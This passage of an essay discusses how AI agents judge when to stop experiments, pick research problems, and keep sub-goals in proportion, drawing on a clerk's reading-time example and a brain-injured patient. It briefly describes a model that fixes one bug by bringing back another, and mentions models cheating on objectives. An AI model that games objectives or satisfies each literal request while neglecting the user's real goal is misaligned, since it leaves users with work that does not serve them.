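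Models were also worse than the experts at some kinds of stopping. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, and rarely abandoned an idea halfway through. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it often wrote down in advance what would make it give up on an experiment. An agent can evidently work out when to stop by reasoning explicitly, with some extra effort, which fits Sutskever's view that a value function saves time but isn't essential.

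There is less evidence that models are good at choosing which problem to solve. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research ideas from AI agents with the papers that people later published. Some of the AI proposals matched none of those papers. Experts who did not know the source of the ideas judged these proposals less feasible, and less likely to succeed, than equally unusual human papers, so a difference in interests probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

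### When the sub-goal goes well and the task does not

An agent with a large task has to divide it into smaller ones, and it can do one of these perfectly while neglecting the whole. Elliot did this when he spent the day reading one of his client's documents.

Suppose a clerk has eight hours to read 40 documents, and that reading a document for t minutes produces √t units of useful understanding, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. The clerk gains the most understanding by reading every document for 12 minutes, which produces 40 × √12, or about 139 units. A clerk whose goal is to understand the first document as well as possible should spend all 480 minutes on it, which produces √480, or about 22 units, less than a sixth as much. The second clerk pursues this goal correctly, but it is the wrong goal to pursue on its own.

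The clerk can correct this by counting the time each document takes from the others. After 12 minutes on any document, another minute adds about 0.14 units of understanding, so the clerk should stop reading when the next minute would add less than that. This threshold plays the same role as the 0.02 in the restaurant search. The clerk can't find it by studying the document more closely, because it depends on how many other documents there are and what the client needs them for.

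Sutskever gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user complains, the model fixes the second bug by bringing back the first. Each time it does what the user has just asked, but the user wanted a program that works.

One response is to state the objective more carefully. Buchanan and Foster showed that training can give a model almost exactly the attitude to risk that its designers choose. But they also note that people who delegate decisions can't specify in advance what they would want in every situation. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, people supplied much of the practical judgement. The objectives worked well partly because people spent about 30 hours on each problem and tried to find ways of cheating before any model could.

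Patients like Elliot suggest that high intelligence and good knowledge of the world are not enough to keep sub-goals in proportion. A designer would be wise not to assume that a system that does well on tests will have this ability. But these cases can't show that a machine needs emotion to have it. The patients lost part of a brain that had always worked with emotion, and a machine may be able to do the same job in another way, just as an autopilot can land a plane without the eyesight a human pilot needs.

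The same failure can also have different causes in a person and a machine. A machine that reads one letter all day may be doing what its instructions require, in which case rewriting them can solve the problem. Elliot already knew that his job was to sort the papers, and his employer's repeated advice made no difference.
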